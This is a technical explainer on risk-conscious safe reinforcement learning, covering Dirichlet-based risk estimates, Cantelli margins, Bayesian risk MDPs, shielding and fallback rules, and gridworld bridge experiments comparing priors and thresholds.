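The tangent is an approximation, but the mean it gives is often exact. If no path uses the same state-action pair twice, each term of the polynomial is a product of independent quantities, so its mean is the product of their means. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves the corresponding result for expected rewards, assuming independent transitions and no repeated states within an episode. Moving right from A and then turning back in B uses two different state-action pairs, so 0.96% is the exact mean of the agent's belief about that risk.

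The estimate goes wrong when the agent repeats itself. Suppose it stands beside an unsafe cell, chooses to stay, succeeds, chooses to stay again and slips into the unsafe cell. Both steps draw on the same Dirichlet distribution. The recursion multiplies the two means, whereas the correct average also includes their covariance:

$$\bar p_{\text{stay}}\,\bar p_{\text{slip}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{stay}}\,\alpha_{\text{slip}}}{\alpha_0^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{stay}}\,p_{\text{slip}}\big] = \frac{\alpha_{\text{stay}}\,\alpha_{\text{slip}}}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)}$$

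For this path, the recursion gives a risk of 4% under Prior 1, where the correct value is 3.3%, and 0.960% under Prior 3, where the correct value is 0.950%. It overestimates the risk because slips are rare on a floor where staying usually works. With two successful stays before the slip, the recursion underestimates the risk under Prior 1, giving 0.8% instead of 0.95%, because one success makes another more likely.

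*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* notes that adding a time step to the state removes all repeated pairs, since staying at step 1 and staying at step 2 then count as different pairs. The error remains here if the two copies are treated as independent, because they share one unknown probability. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe work from 2007 in which Mannor and co-authors approximated both the bias and the variance of a policy's estimated value. RCRL corrects only for the variance.

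### Cantelli's inequality

RCRL now has a mean and a variance for each action and needs a single number to compare with the threshold. It uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. For any random variable $\varrho$ with a finite variance and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\Pr\big(\varrho \le \mathbb{E}[\varrho]+\lambda\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\varrho]+\lambda^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the required confidence $C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the margin. With RCRL's approximations for the mean and variance, the upper risk estimate is

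$$\Phi = \bar\varrho^{\,m}(s,a) + \sqrt{\bar V^m(s,a)\,\frac{C}{1-C}}$$

The margin is one standard deviation at $C=0.5$, three at $C=0.9$ and almost ten at $C=0.99$.

The untried action from the start of this section has a mean risk of 0.0625 with a standard deviation of 0.0587, so at $C=0.9$ the upper risk estimate is $0.0625+3\times0.0587=0.239$. For a single step, the 90% quantile can also be computed exactly, because one component of a Dirichlet distribution follows a beta distribution. This quantile, the level that the risk stays below with probability 90% under the agent's belief, is 0.142.

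| Required confidence | Upper risk estimate (Φ) | Exact quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| 99% | 64.7% | 26.4% |

Mitta and colleagues describe Φ as the lowest risk level at which the agent can have the required confidence, which is true if the agent uses only the mean and variance of the risk. Those two numbers are also compatible with a 90% chance that the risk is 4.3% and a 10% chance that it is 23.9%, and Cantelli's inequality must hold in that case too. A Dirichlet belief has a smoother shape, so an agent that uses that shape can justify a smaller margin. Assuming a normal distribution would make the margin too small. At 99% confidence, it gives a risk level of 19.9%, while the exact level is 26.4%.

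Φ's extra caution is useful because Φ, when computed from the true mean and variance, is also an upper bound on the average risk across the worst $1-C$ share of the belief. For the untried action, the average across the worst tenth is 19.6%, which exceeds the exact 90% quantile but not Φ.

Φ never falls below the mean, whatever the required confidence $C$. This suits RCRL, which lowers $C$ as the agent revisits a state. With exact quantiles, lowering $C$ towards zero would also push every risk estimate towards zero, and the agent would eventually accept almost any action.

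The margin can also block an action that satisfies the limit. Under Prior 3, moving right from A has a mean risk of 0.96% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Even at $C=0.5$, Φ is 1.9%, so an agent with a 1% threshold rejects the move. Yet the true risk is 0.96% if the agent retreats afterwards, and the agent's belief assigns a probability of about 65% to the risk being below 1%. Using the exact 50% quantile, which is 0.67%, would allow the move. Without new observations of these transitions, RCRL accepts it only once $C$ falls below about 0.002.

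### Approximate moments in an exact inequality

Cantelli's inequality holds for the true mean and variance of the believed risk, whereas RCRL inserts approximations. For one step the polynomial is linear, so the approximations are exact and the agent's belief really does support the stated confidence. For longer horizons Mitta and colleagues call the result an "approximate bound", and the product $xy$ shows where the error comes from. If $x$ and $y$ are independent, the exact variance is

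$$\mathrm{Var}[xy] = \bar y^2\,\mathrm{Var}[x] + \bar x^2\,\mathrm{Var}[y] + \mathrm{Var}[x]\,\mathrm{Var}[y]$$

The delta method drops the last term, which is never negative. More generally, when no path repeats a state-action pair, the tangent leaves out only non-negative contributions, so RCRL's variance is either right or too small, and any error is on the unsafe side.

Under Prior 3, the missing term changes the standard deviation for moving right from A by only 0.02%. Under Prior 1, the method gives 4.6 percentage points instead of the correct 5.3. The method is least accurate for chains of unlikely events. Under Prior 3, it underestimates the standard deviation by 18% for two particular slips in a row and by 34% for three.

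In these examples the slack in Cantelli's inequality can make up for the error. For moving right from A under Prior 1 at $C=0.9$, Φ is 17.9% instead of the 20.0% that the exact variance would give, but it is still above the exact quantile of about 10.4%. Mitta and colleagues don't prove that the slack is always enough. Their convergence theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data, when the agent needs the margin least.

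An agent could avoid this error where no states repeat. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* shows that the exact variance then satisfies a backward recursion like the one for the mean. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) earlier derived an upper bound on the variance of Q-values in the same way, but for the opposite purpose of steering an agent towards actions it knows little about.

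### Sampling from the belief

The agent could also sample instead of using the formulas. It would draw, say, 1,000 complete sets of transition probabilities from its Dirichlet distributions, compute the polynomial for each, and take the 900th smallest result as an estimate of the 90% quantile. This handles repeated pairs correctly because each draw uses the same value wherever a transition occurs. With at most 25 two-step paths per action on the grid, the amount of computation is moderate, though it grows quickly with the horizon.

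Another option is to assume the worst case within a region of plausible transition probabilities, but this can be far more pessimistic than using a quantile. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with Dirichlet parameters of 10, 10 and 1, in which only the third outcome is bad. A region built from 100 samples of the belief extends a total distance of 0.277 from the mean, enough to raise the probability of the bad outcome from 4.8% to 18.6%, while the exact 80% quantile of that probability is 7.7%. The region is more pessimistic because it has to cover deviations in every direction, including those that make the agent safer. Interval methods based on Hoeffding's inequality also assume the worst case, but they don't need a prior.

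In reinforcement learning, "posterior sampling" usually refers to a much less cautious method, in which the agent draws one set of transition probabilities and acts as if it were true. This is an effective way to explore because an uncertain action sometimes looks excellent and gets tried. It would be a poor safety check, because for the untried action with a mean risk of 6.25%, a single draw falls below a 1% threshold 14% of the time.

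### Bayesian risk MDPs

RCRL passes mean risks backwards through the recursion and adds one margin at the end. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) introduced a framework that allows for uncertainty at every step instead. In the discounted version that later papers use, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho_{s,a}\Big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\Big\}$$

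The inner sum is uncertain because $P$ is. The risk measure $\rho_{s,a}$ reduces the sum's distribution under the agent's belief to one number, such as a low quantile or the average over the worst tenth (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). If $\rho_{s,a}$ is the mean, the equation is the usual one for an MDP with mean transition probabilities. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* applies the risk measure at each step, as here, while *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies it once, to the whole objective. RCRL is closer to the second approach, because its margin reflects the distribution of the whole $m$-step risk.

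Allowing for uncertainty at every step compounds the pessimism. Under Prior 1, the 90% quantile is 43.8% both for reaching B from A and for slipping from B into the unsafe cell. A step-by-step calculation multiplies these quantiles to get a two-step risk of 19.2%. This is almost twice the exact quantile of 10.4% because the calculation assumes that both unknown probabilities are unfavourable at once.

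In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu use two risk measures at each step. The inner one covers chance outcomes under known transition probabilities, and the outer one covers uncertainty about those probabilities. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. The inner measure is the average income of the poorest 5% under a given distribution, and the outer one averages this over the least favourable half of the distributions the policymaker considers possible.

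For coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR, they prove that the resulting equation has an optimal policy. They also bound the error in a policy's value by the outer risk of the distance between the believed and true transition probabilities. Their algorithm estimates the equation by sampling, and its values converge to within a chosen tolerance of the optimum for the true environment.

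The convergence proof requires the agent to keep taking some actions at random forever, including any dangerous ones. Han, He and Liu also prove that a finite number of observations suffices for a near-optimal policy when beliefs are Dirichlet and both measures are CVaR. But their formula requires about $1.6\times10^{15}$ steps for 400 states, a discount factor of 0.9, costs of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and both CVaR levels at 0.5, even if the agent visits all 2,000 state-action pairs equally often.

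Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, take $\rho_{s,a}$ to be the quantile at level $\alpha$. They prove that for a fixed policy that keeps visiting every state, the resulting value differs from the true value by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of observations $N$. Before it spreads to other states, the average shift at state $s$ is approximately

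$$z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]}{\bar n_s N}}$$

times the discount factor. Here $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, $\bar n_s$ is the share of observations made in state $s$, and the variance is over the next state $s'$. Levels below 0.5 make $z_\alpha$ negative and penalise uncertainty. Levels above 0.5 reward it. RCRL's margin also shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, but it never turns into a bonus.

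Optimising the quantile of a policy's total value directly is NP-hard in general. Song and colleagues prove that the step-by-step value gives a lower bound for the whole policy, which holds in all $S$ states at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under the agent's belief, if each step uses the stricter level $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/S}$. For 90% confidence on a 400-state grid, this means using the 0.026% quantile at every step. This raises the upper estimate for a single slip under Prior 2 from 14.2%, at the ordinary 90% level, to 42%.

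A fixed low quantile can also stop the agent from learning. In RiverSwim, a test in which the agent must move along a chain of states to reach a distant reward, agents with fixed quantile levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start of a ten-state chain. Song and colleagues therefore start with low quantiles and raise them over time, most of all for actions the agent has rarely tried. They prove that, averaged over the prior, the agent's regret (the expected reward it loses compared with an optimal policy) grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

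They tested the same schedule on a small frozen lake where a shortcut led into a hole with probability 70% or 90%. The schedule lost less reward than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but the more cautious 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3.

Song and colleagues distinguish this problem from safe exploration because the risk they address comes from limited data, not from the environment itself. Their regret bound limits lost reward but does not separately limit how often the agent falls into a hole. The schedule eventually favours rarely tried actions because they are uncertain, and on the bridge those would include stepping off the edge.

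## Refusing actions, and acting when none is acceptable

Once RCRL has an upper risk estimate Φ for every action, it can rule out those whose estimate exceeds the threshold Φ_max. If it rules out every action, the agent still has to act, since even staying put is an action that can end in a slip.

### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the agent is in state $s$, which it has visited $n$ times before. One step of RCRL then runs as follows:

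1. For each action $a$, compute the expected $m$-step risk, its variance and Φ, using the required confidence $C(n)$.
2. Put every action with Φ ≤ Φ_max into the allowed set $A_{safe}$.
3. If $A_{safe}$ is empty, fill it with the action that has the lowest expected risk, or with all such actions if there is a tie.
4. Draw an action from $A_{safe}$, favouring high Q-values.
5. Take the action and observe the next state and the reward.
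6. Add 1 to the Dirichlet parameter of the observed transition, and update the Q-value of the action taken.

For the draw, Mitta and colleagues suggest the softmax rule:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\mathcal T}}{\sum_{b \in A_{safe}} e^{Q(s,b)/\mathcal T}}$$

The temperature $\mathcal T$ controls how strongly the agent prefers high Q-values. If two allowed actions have Q-values of 0.2 and 0.1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\mathcal T = 0.1$ and almost always at $\mathcal T = 0.01$. If all Q-values start at zero, the agent chooses uniformly from the allowed set until it finds a reward.

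Risk does not affect the draw itself. With a threshold of 1%, an action with a Φ of 0.9% and one with a Φ of 0.01% are equally likely to be drawn if their Q-values are equal.

### The reward learner and the risk learner

The pessimistic learner carries out the first three steps and the optimistic learner carries out the fourth. Both learn from every transition. The risk estimates restrict which actions the agent can take, but the Q-values never change the risk estimates. A large reward therefore can't make a dangerous action acceptable, as it could if the designer only subtracted a penalty for accidents from the reward.

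In some other systems, the learner proposes an action and a shield replaces it if it is unsafe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the critic, the component that estimates values, should learn from the action executed and not only from the one proposed. Otherwise the critic could credit a dangerous proposal with the results of the safe action that replaced it. RCRL avoids this because the agent draws only from the allowed set and updates the Q-value of the action it took.

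Cautious RL, Hasanbeig and colleagues' 2020 version, discards actions whose risk exceeds its critical probability and gradually opens the rest, starting with the least risky. Among the open actions, the agent chooses the one that maximises $Q(s,a) - r_p U_H(s,a)$, where $U_H$ is the worst-case risk estimate and $r_p$ is the reward for progress on the task. Cautious RL therefore still weighs risk against reward among actions below the limit, which RCRL does not do.

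RCRL does not limit how many actions are open to the agent. Where no unsafe state lies within $m$ steps, the expected risk and its variance are both zero, so every action is open on the first visit. Under the 2020 rule, only one action is open on the first visit to any state, however far it is from danger. The 2020 pseudo-code does not specify what to do in a state where every action reaches the critical probability.

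### Lowering the required confidence

Mitta and colleagues require the schedule $C(n)$ to start below 1 and fall towards zero as the agent revisits a state, but they give no formula for it. They reason that the agent should begin with actions it is very confident about, but may need to try less certain ones to find a good policy.

For example, suppose $C(n) = 0.9/(n+1)$ and the threshold is 10%. The untried action from the previous section has a mean one-step risk of 6.25% under Prior 2. Suppose also that the agent keeps returning to this state but always takes a different action.

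| Earlier visits to the state | Required confidence | Φ of the untried action | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 23.9% | No |
| 1 | 45% | 11.6% | No |
| 2 | 30% | 10.1% | No |
| 3 | 22.5% | 9.4% | Yes |

The agent has learned nothing about this action between the first row and the last, so it still assigns a 21% probability to the true risk exceeding 10%. The action becomes allowed only because the agent requires less confidence.

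$C$ depends on visits to the state because, if it depended on how often the agent had tried the action itself, an untried action would face the strictest requirement forever. For actions that the agent does try, however, the margin shrinks both because more data reduces the variance and because the schedule reduces the multiplier on it.

At $C=0$, the confidence statement is trivial, because the risk lies below any number with a probability of at least zero. Φ is then the expected risk. Comparing it with the threshold still limits the average risk under the agent's belief, but no longer accounts for how uncertain that belief is.

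*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses a stricter rule for expanding what an agent may do. The algorithm constructs a larger safe region from one set of data and adopts it only if it passes a test on a separate set, so repeated visits alone are not enough to expand the region.

### The fallback rule

When no action is acceptable, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk. This is the "safety mode" on which Mitta and colleagues base their definition of risk. They add that the rule allows the agent to keep making progress.

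The fallback ignores the uncertainty margin. This is reasonable for a single move, because the chance of an accident on that move depends only on the mean of the belief. More seriously, the rule sets no upper limit on the risk it accepts. Suppose an agent with Prior 1 slips into a cell with unsafe cells on both sides, and has never tried any action there. All five actions look equally risky, so it picks one at random. Three have a true one-step risk of 2%, and the two sideways moves have a risk of 97%, so the average risk is 40%, forty times a threshold of 1%. Better knowledge wouldn't always help, because some states, such as the last cells of the conveyor belt described earlier, have no safe action.

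In the limit as $C$ falls to zero, the filter never allows an action whose expected risk exceeds Φ_max, but the fallback can still choose one at any time. Mitta and colleagues' claim that the agent never takes such an action in this limit is therefore true only of the filter.

A shield may also need its fallback often. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that has a fallback and learns transition probabilities during training. Its model was first updated after 1,000 episodes. Until then, the cautious version of the shield mostly used the fallback because every action seemed unsafe. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, it kept doing so for most of training.

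Some earlier methods that Mitta and colleagues review hand control to a known safe policy or a human expert, if one is available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes recovery policies, which an agent trains specifically to get out of risky regions. These alternatives may choose better actions than RCRL's fallback, but they can't make a state safe if it has no safe action.

### The trap at state (13, 1)

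The fallback can also stop the agent from learning. Suppose the agent stands at the edge of a wide unsafe area it has never approached and looks two steps ahead. The table gives the expected risk of each action before the agent has observed anything.

| Action | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away from the edge | 32% | 7.4% | 1.03% |
| Staying, or moving along the edge | 32% | 11.7% | 1.98% |
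| Moving into the unsafe area | 32% | 76.2% | 96.0% |

With a threshold of 1%, the agent refuses every action under all three priors, even without a margin. Under Priors 2 and 3, the fallback sends it away from the edge. Under Prior 1, which is flat, the five actions tie, so the agent picks one at random. On the real floor, this gives it a 20% chance of entering the unsafe area on its next move.

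Suppose the agent chooses to stay and nothing happens. The estimate for staying falls to 28.9%, while the others fall only to 31.3%. Staying now has the lowest expected risk, so the agent chooses it again, and every harmless repetition widens the gap. Mitta and colleagues found this behaviour in a run with Prior 1 and a 1% threshold. The agent happened to choose "stay" on its first visit to state (13, 1) and repeated it on every later turn there until it slipped off. It visited that state far more often than any other.

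In the example, staying at the edge isn't safe. The agent slips on 4% of its moves, so it stays for 25 moves on average before slipping, and one slip in four takes it into the unsafe area. One such accident may not change the agent's choice. After six harmless stays and one accident, the estimated risk of staying is 29.7%, still below the 31.3% for the other actions.

Lowering the required confidence doesn't let the agent try other actions, because it removes the margin above the expected risk but doesn't change the expected risk itself. For every untried action, that risk is still at least 20%, the prior probability that the action leads straight into the unsafe area. After the agent has stayed in place a few hundred times without harm, the estimated risk of staying can fall below 1%. The agent then leaves safety mode, but staying is the only action that meets the risk limit.

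### Why refused actions stay refused

Mitta and colleagues regard this repetition as specific to a flat prior combined with an overly strict threshold. They also describe a problem that can arise with any prior. If an action's expected risk under the agent's initial belief exceeds Φ_max, the agent may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. They consider this intended behavior, since an agent that avoids whatever it believes is too dangerous may be unable to explore every state.

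The agent can therefore correct an underestimate of an action's risk, because it takes the action and eventually observes the slips, but if it overestimates the risk and refuses the action, it gets no observations that could lower the estimate. RCRL keeps a separate belief for each state-action pair, so experience with other actions can't correct its estimate of where the refused one leads.

Experience can still change what the agent expects to happen after a refused action. In the example of cells A and B, the 4% risk of moving right from A under Prior 1 is the product of a 20% chance of reaching B and a 20% risk there. If the agent reaches B some other way and turns back 20 times without slipping, the risk in B falls to 4% and the risk of moving right from A to 0.8%. The action can then pass a 1% threshold once $C$ is close enough to zero, even though the agent has never tried it. A refused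 action can't become acceptable this way if the danger lies in its first step.

Brorholt and colleagues had the same problem with their shield. A cautious shield blocks actions known to be risky, but it also blocks actions whose estimates are too rough to show whether they are risky. RCRL's belief separates these two cases because it has both a mean and a variance. Φ then combines the mean and variance into one number, so the filter treats the two cases alike.

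Refusing uncertain actions can make the final policy less safe. In the aircraft simulation, the agent first found an imperfect route, and its repeated visits made that route look safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

### Getting information about refused actions

A more informative prior solves the problem at the edge without accidents. Prior 2 overestimates the risk of slipping but correctly gives the intended move the highest probability, which is enough to make the agent retreat. However, the designer has to know in advance that the intended move is the most likely outcome.

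A higher threshold lets the agent collect the data itself. At 33%, the agent can accept all five actions at the edge under Prior 1 once $C$ is close to zero, including moving into the unsafe area, since each has an expected risk of 32%. Entering that area once raises the estimated risk of the move to about 43%, and the agent then refuses it. One accident may therefore be enough for a given cell, but the agent may need one in every cell along the edge.

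Brorholt and colleagues instead have the agent ignore the shield with a probability of 5% on each move and pick at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. On the slippery floor, this would add about 1 percentage point to the risk of each move at the edge, which alone would use up a 1% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations may be unavoidable when an agent has to learn an unknown environment.

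The fallback also allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the best available, where κ is 1 percentage point by default. This gives the agent a choice between nearly equivalent actions, but it wouldn't free an agent with Prior 1 from the trap. After one harmless stay, the other actions are already 2.4 points worse than staying. Raising κ to 5 points would keep them available for one more harmless stay, but it would also allow the move into the unsafe area, which has the same estimate as the other untried actions.

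The agent can avoid these experiments if it can learn about a dangerous action from a safe one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. The algorithm receives a function that matches the outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another, and a bound $\Delta$ on how much their probabilities differ:

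$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - P(\alpha(s') \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\big| \le \Delta$$

Here $\alpha(s')$ is the outcome of the second pair that corresponds to $s'$. $\Delta$ is zero for a walker who moves the same way on both ropes. The agent follows a promising route only once it can establish that the route is safe. Until then, it explores safe pairs that provide more information about the route.

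On the slippery grid, an agent that knew the floor was the same everywhere could practise away from the edge. Under Prior 1, RCRL needs 95 slip-free moves for each action in each cell, but here 95 for each action would cover every cell. The agent can also use an approximate analogy. If $\Delta$ is 0.02 and outcomes match one to one, a 1% chance of slipping away from the edge means at most a 2% chance at the edge. But someone has to supply the analogy, and if the floor is icier near the edge than $\Delta$ allows, the agent's confidence will be unjustified.

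Evidence can also come from outside the agent's training run. *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes transferring knowledge of risk from related environments, such as simulations. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from an existing dataset and a list of safe and unsafe states. Such a dataset may include actions that a cautious agent would have refused, but a person or another agent had to take those actions to produce the data.

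### Which policy Q-learning can end with

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that restricting the agent's choices doesn't affect the convergence of Q-learning, because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can estimate the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. However, convergence depends on the agent trying every action, and an action it always refuses keeps its initial Q-value.

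They say that, in the limit, the filter blocks only critically unsafe actions, which an optimal policy would never take anyway. But they add that the threshold can change the final policy where safety conflicts with optimality. This happens easily with discounted rewards. Suppose one route to the goal takes 10 moves, one of which has a 5% chance of a fatal slip, and another takes 14 moves and is safe. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the short route has an expected return of $0.95 \times 0.9^9$, or 0.37, and the long one $0.9^{13}$, or 0.25. Ordinary Q-learning would learn to take the short route, while an agent that refuses the risky move has to take the long one.

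The threshold therefore helps define the task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on a slippery cliff beside lava with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Each threshold sets a minimum distance the agent must keep from the lava.

How far ahead the filter looks can matter just as much. In one environment that Brorholt and colleagues tested, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip, then follows that road for 100 steps. When the filter looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent learned to take the more rewarding road, earning 9.57 on average and having an accident in 40.1% of episodes. When the filter looked 100 steps ahead or more, the agent took the safe road, earning 5.12 with no accidents.

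A policy that is free to take any risk is a poor benchmark for a filtered agent. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* instead compares its agent with a "safe-optimal" policy, the best policy among those that never take a dangerous action and can always return to the initial safe region. Mitta and colleagues say that safety comes before maximising reward in RCRL, but they don't define an equivalent benchmark.

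The Q-values can also mislead a filtered agent. RCRL's update uses the highest Q-value in the new state, even if it belongs to an action that the agent would refuse there. This does no harm if the agent has never tried the action and its Q-value is still zero. But an action may pass the filter at first under an overconfident prior, bring a reward, and then fail the filter after a few slips. Its Q-value stays high because the agent no longer takes it, and the states leading to it look valuable too. The agent may then keep returning to a state where it can't take the action that made the state attractive. Taking the maximum over only the allowed actions would avoid this and add little computation, because the agent has to work out which actions are allowed before its next move anyway.

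## What the experiments found

Mitta and colleagues ran most of their tests of RCRL on the slippery 20-by-20 grid with the bridge, where an episode also ends after 400 moves. Each setting pairs a prior with a risk threshold, and the results are averages over ten agents that trained for 500 episodes each. Agents with Prior 1 and a 1% threshold had not found a near-optimal route by then, and neither had agents running ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for accidents, so both groups trained for 1,500 episodes.

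### Accidents on the bridge

The table covers the version with five actions. An accident means entering an unsafe cell, and the last column follows by subtraction.

| Setting | Episodes | Crossings | Accidents | Episodes with an accident | Episodes that ran out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1, threshold 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9% | 38.4% |
| Prior 1, threshold 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
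| Prior 2, threshold 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 23.0% |
| Prior 2, threshold 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Prior 3, threshold 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9% | 15.6% |
| Prior 3, threshold 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0% | 6.3% |

The AAAI version has the same counts, though its table rounds the 0.33% threshold to 0.3%.

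The percentages understate the gap between Q-learning and most RCRL settings, because Q-learning had three times as many episodes to improve. It made almost no crossings in its first 500 episodes, and only about 95 of its 1,500 episodes ran out of moves, so roughly 400 or more of the first 500 must have ended in accidents. RCRL with Prior 1 and a 33% threshold had 54 accidents.

Prior 1 contains no information about which outcome an action favours, so prior knowledge of the floor can't explain that difference. Much of the difference may arise because only the RCRL agent can see unsafe cells before it enters them. Mitta and colleagues did not test an agent that could see unsafe cells but used the expected risk without the margin for uncertainty. The results therefore don't show how much the margin contributes, although it is the main addition to the 2020 method.

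For agents with Prior 1, a looser threshold made training safer. With a 1% threshold, they crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in the first 500 episodes, and more than half of the runs had still not converged after 1,500. One reason is the trap at state (13, 1), where the agent kept repeating one action. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig et al., 2024) describes a more general form of this problem, in which an agent that relies on a learned model tends to reinforce its existing estimates, especially early in training and without an informative prior.

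With Prior 2, the same change of threshold had the opposite effect. Accidents rose from 0.5 to 32.1, and crossings increased by about 40. A designer therefore has to consider the prior when choosing the threshold. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar difficulty with a fixed level of caution. On two simulated control tasks, low settings often led to violations, while a high one prevented the agent from learning to earn reward.

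### Why the more accurate prior led to more accidents

Although Prior 3 matches the real floor exactly, its agents averaged 14.4 accidents with a 1% threshold, compared with 0.5 for agents with Prior 2. Mitta and colleagues attribute the difference to moves that take the agent next to an unsafe cell. Prior 2 overstates the chance of then slipping into that cell about sixfold, so its agents are more likely to refuse such moves.

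In the example of cells A and B, the expected risk of moving right from A is just under the 1% threshold with Prior 3 but well above it with Prior 2, so only an agent with Prior 3 can accept the move without new evidence.

Maps of the agents' visits support this explanation. Agents with Prior 3 regularly passed through state (13, 8), which is next to the unsafe state (12, 8). Agents with Prior 2 usually went one cell further right before moving up to row 13, because (12, 9) is safe.

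The accident counts fit too. An agent next to one unsafe cell has a 1% chance of slipping into it on each move that isn't aimed at that cell. At that rate, 14.4 accidents imply about 1,440 moves next to unsafe cells in 500 episodes, or roughly three per episode. For Prior 2, 0.5 accidents imply about 50 such moves, or one every ten episodes. The bridge must therefore be wide enough for an agent to cross while rarely standing next to an unsafe cell.

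An agent with Prior 2 was safer because it overestimated the risk, which had much the same effect as a stricter threshold. A designer with an accurate prior can get that effect by lowering the threshold. With Prior 3 and a threshold of 0.33%, agents averaged 1.1 accidents and 421.3 crossings, about 37 more crossings than with Prior 2 and a 1% threshold. They also converged to near-optimal behaviour within 150 episodes instead of about 300. They had more accidents, 11 among ten agents compared with 5 among ten for Prior 2, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

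Prior 2 also carries less weight than Prior 3, so an agent with Prior 2 adds a larger margin for uncertainty. Testing a prior with the means of Prior 3 and the weight of Prior 2 would have separated the two effects.

### Adding diagonal moves

Mitta and colleagues repeated the experiment with four diagonal moves added, for a total of nine actions. They ran the same number of episodes for each setting as before.

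| Setting | Crossings | Accidents | Ran out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1, threshold 1% | 23.3% | 34.9% | 41.9% |
| Prior 1, threshold 33% | 59.8% | 34.7% | 5.5% |
| Prior 2, threshold 1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 93.6% |
| Prior 2, threshold 33% | 88.9% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Prior 3, threshold 1% | 78.3% | 3.1% | 18.6% |
| Prior 3, threshold 0.33% | 86.0% | 0.4% | 13.6% |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 24.5% | 74.6% | 0.9% |

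The setting that had been safest in the five-action test now almost stopped the agent from reaching the goal. With Prior 2 and a 1% threshold, agents averaged 17.6 crossings and 14.5 accidents in 500 episodes. Agents with Prior 3 and the same threshold had a similar number of accidents, 15.4, but only 0.04 per crossing, compared with 0.82 for Prior 2.

Mitta and colleagues suggest that the threshold was too low. A calculation shows how this could happen, assuming that Prior 2 still gives the intended move a parameter of 12 and each of the eight other outcomes a parameter of 1. Every slip then has a mean probability of 1/20, or 5%. If the agent is two cells from the straight edge of a wide unsafe area, three possible slips take it to the edge even when it tries to move away, and from there three slips lead into the unsafe area. The lowest two-step risk of any action is therefore 3/20 × 3/20,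 or 2.25%. With five actions, it was 0.39%.

An agent with Prior 2 and a 1% threshold would therefore refuse every action as soon as it saw such an edge. It would have to repeat one action in that cell about 25 times without slipping before the estimate for that action fell to 1%. Under Prior 3, the same two-step risk is only 0.08%, so the agent can keep exploring. Raising the threshold to 33% also lets an agent with Prior 2 keep exploring, and agents with those settings made 444.7 crossings with 38.9 accidents.

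The diagonal moves also tripled the accident rate for Prior 1 with a 33% threshold, from 10.8% to 34.7%. If the flat prior covers nine outcomes, every untried action at a straight edge has a two-step risk of 44%, which is above the threshold, so the agent rejects them all and picks one at random. Three of the nine moves there lead into the unsafe area, compared with one of five without the diagonals.

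### Why cautious agents usually learned faster

Q-learning converged in only about half of its runs on the five-action bridge, after 300 to 1,500 episodes. For four of the RCRL settings, all ten agents converged within 150 to 300 episodes. Mitta and colleagues discuss one exception, Prior 1 with a 1% threshold, which seemed to converge even more slowly than Q-learning.

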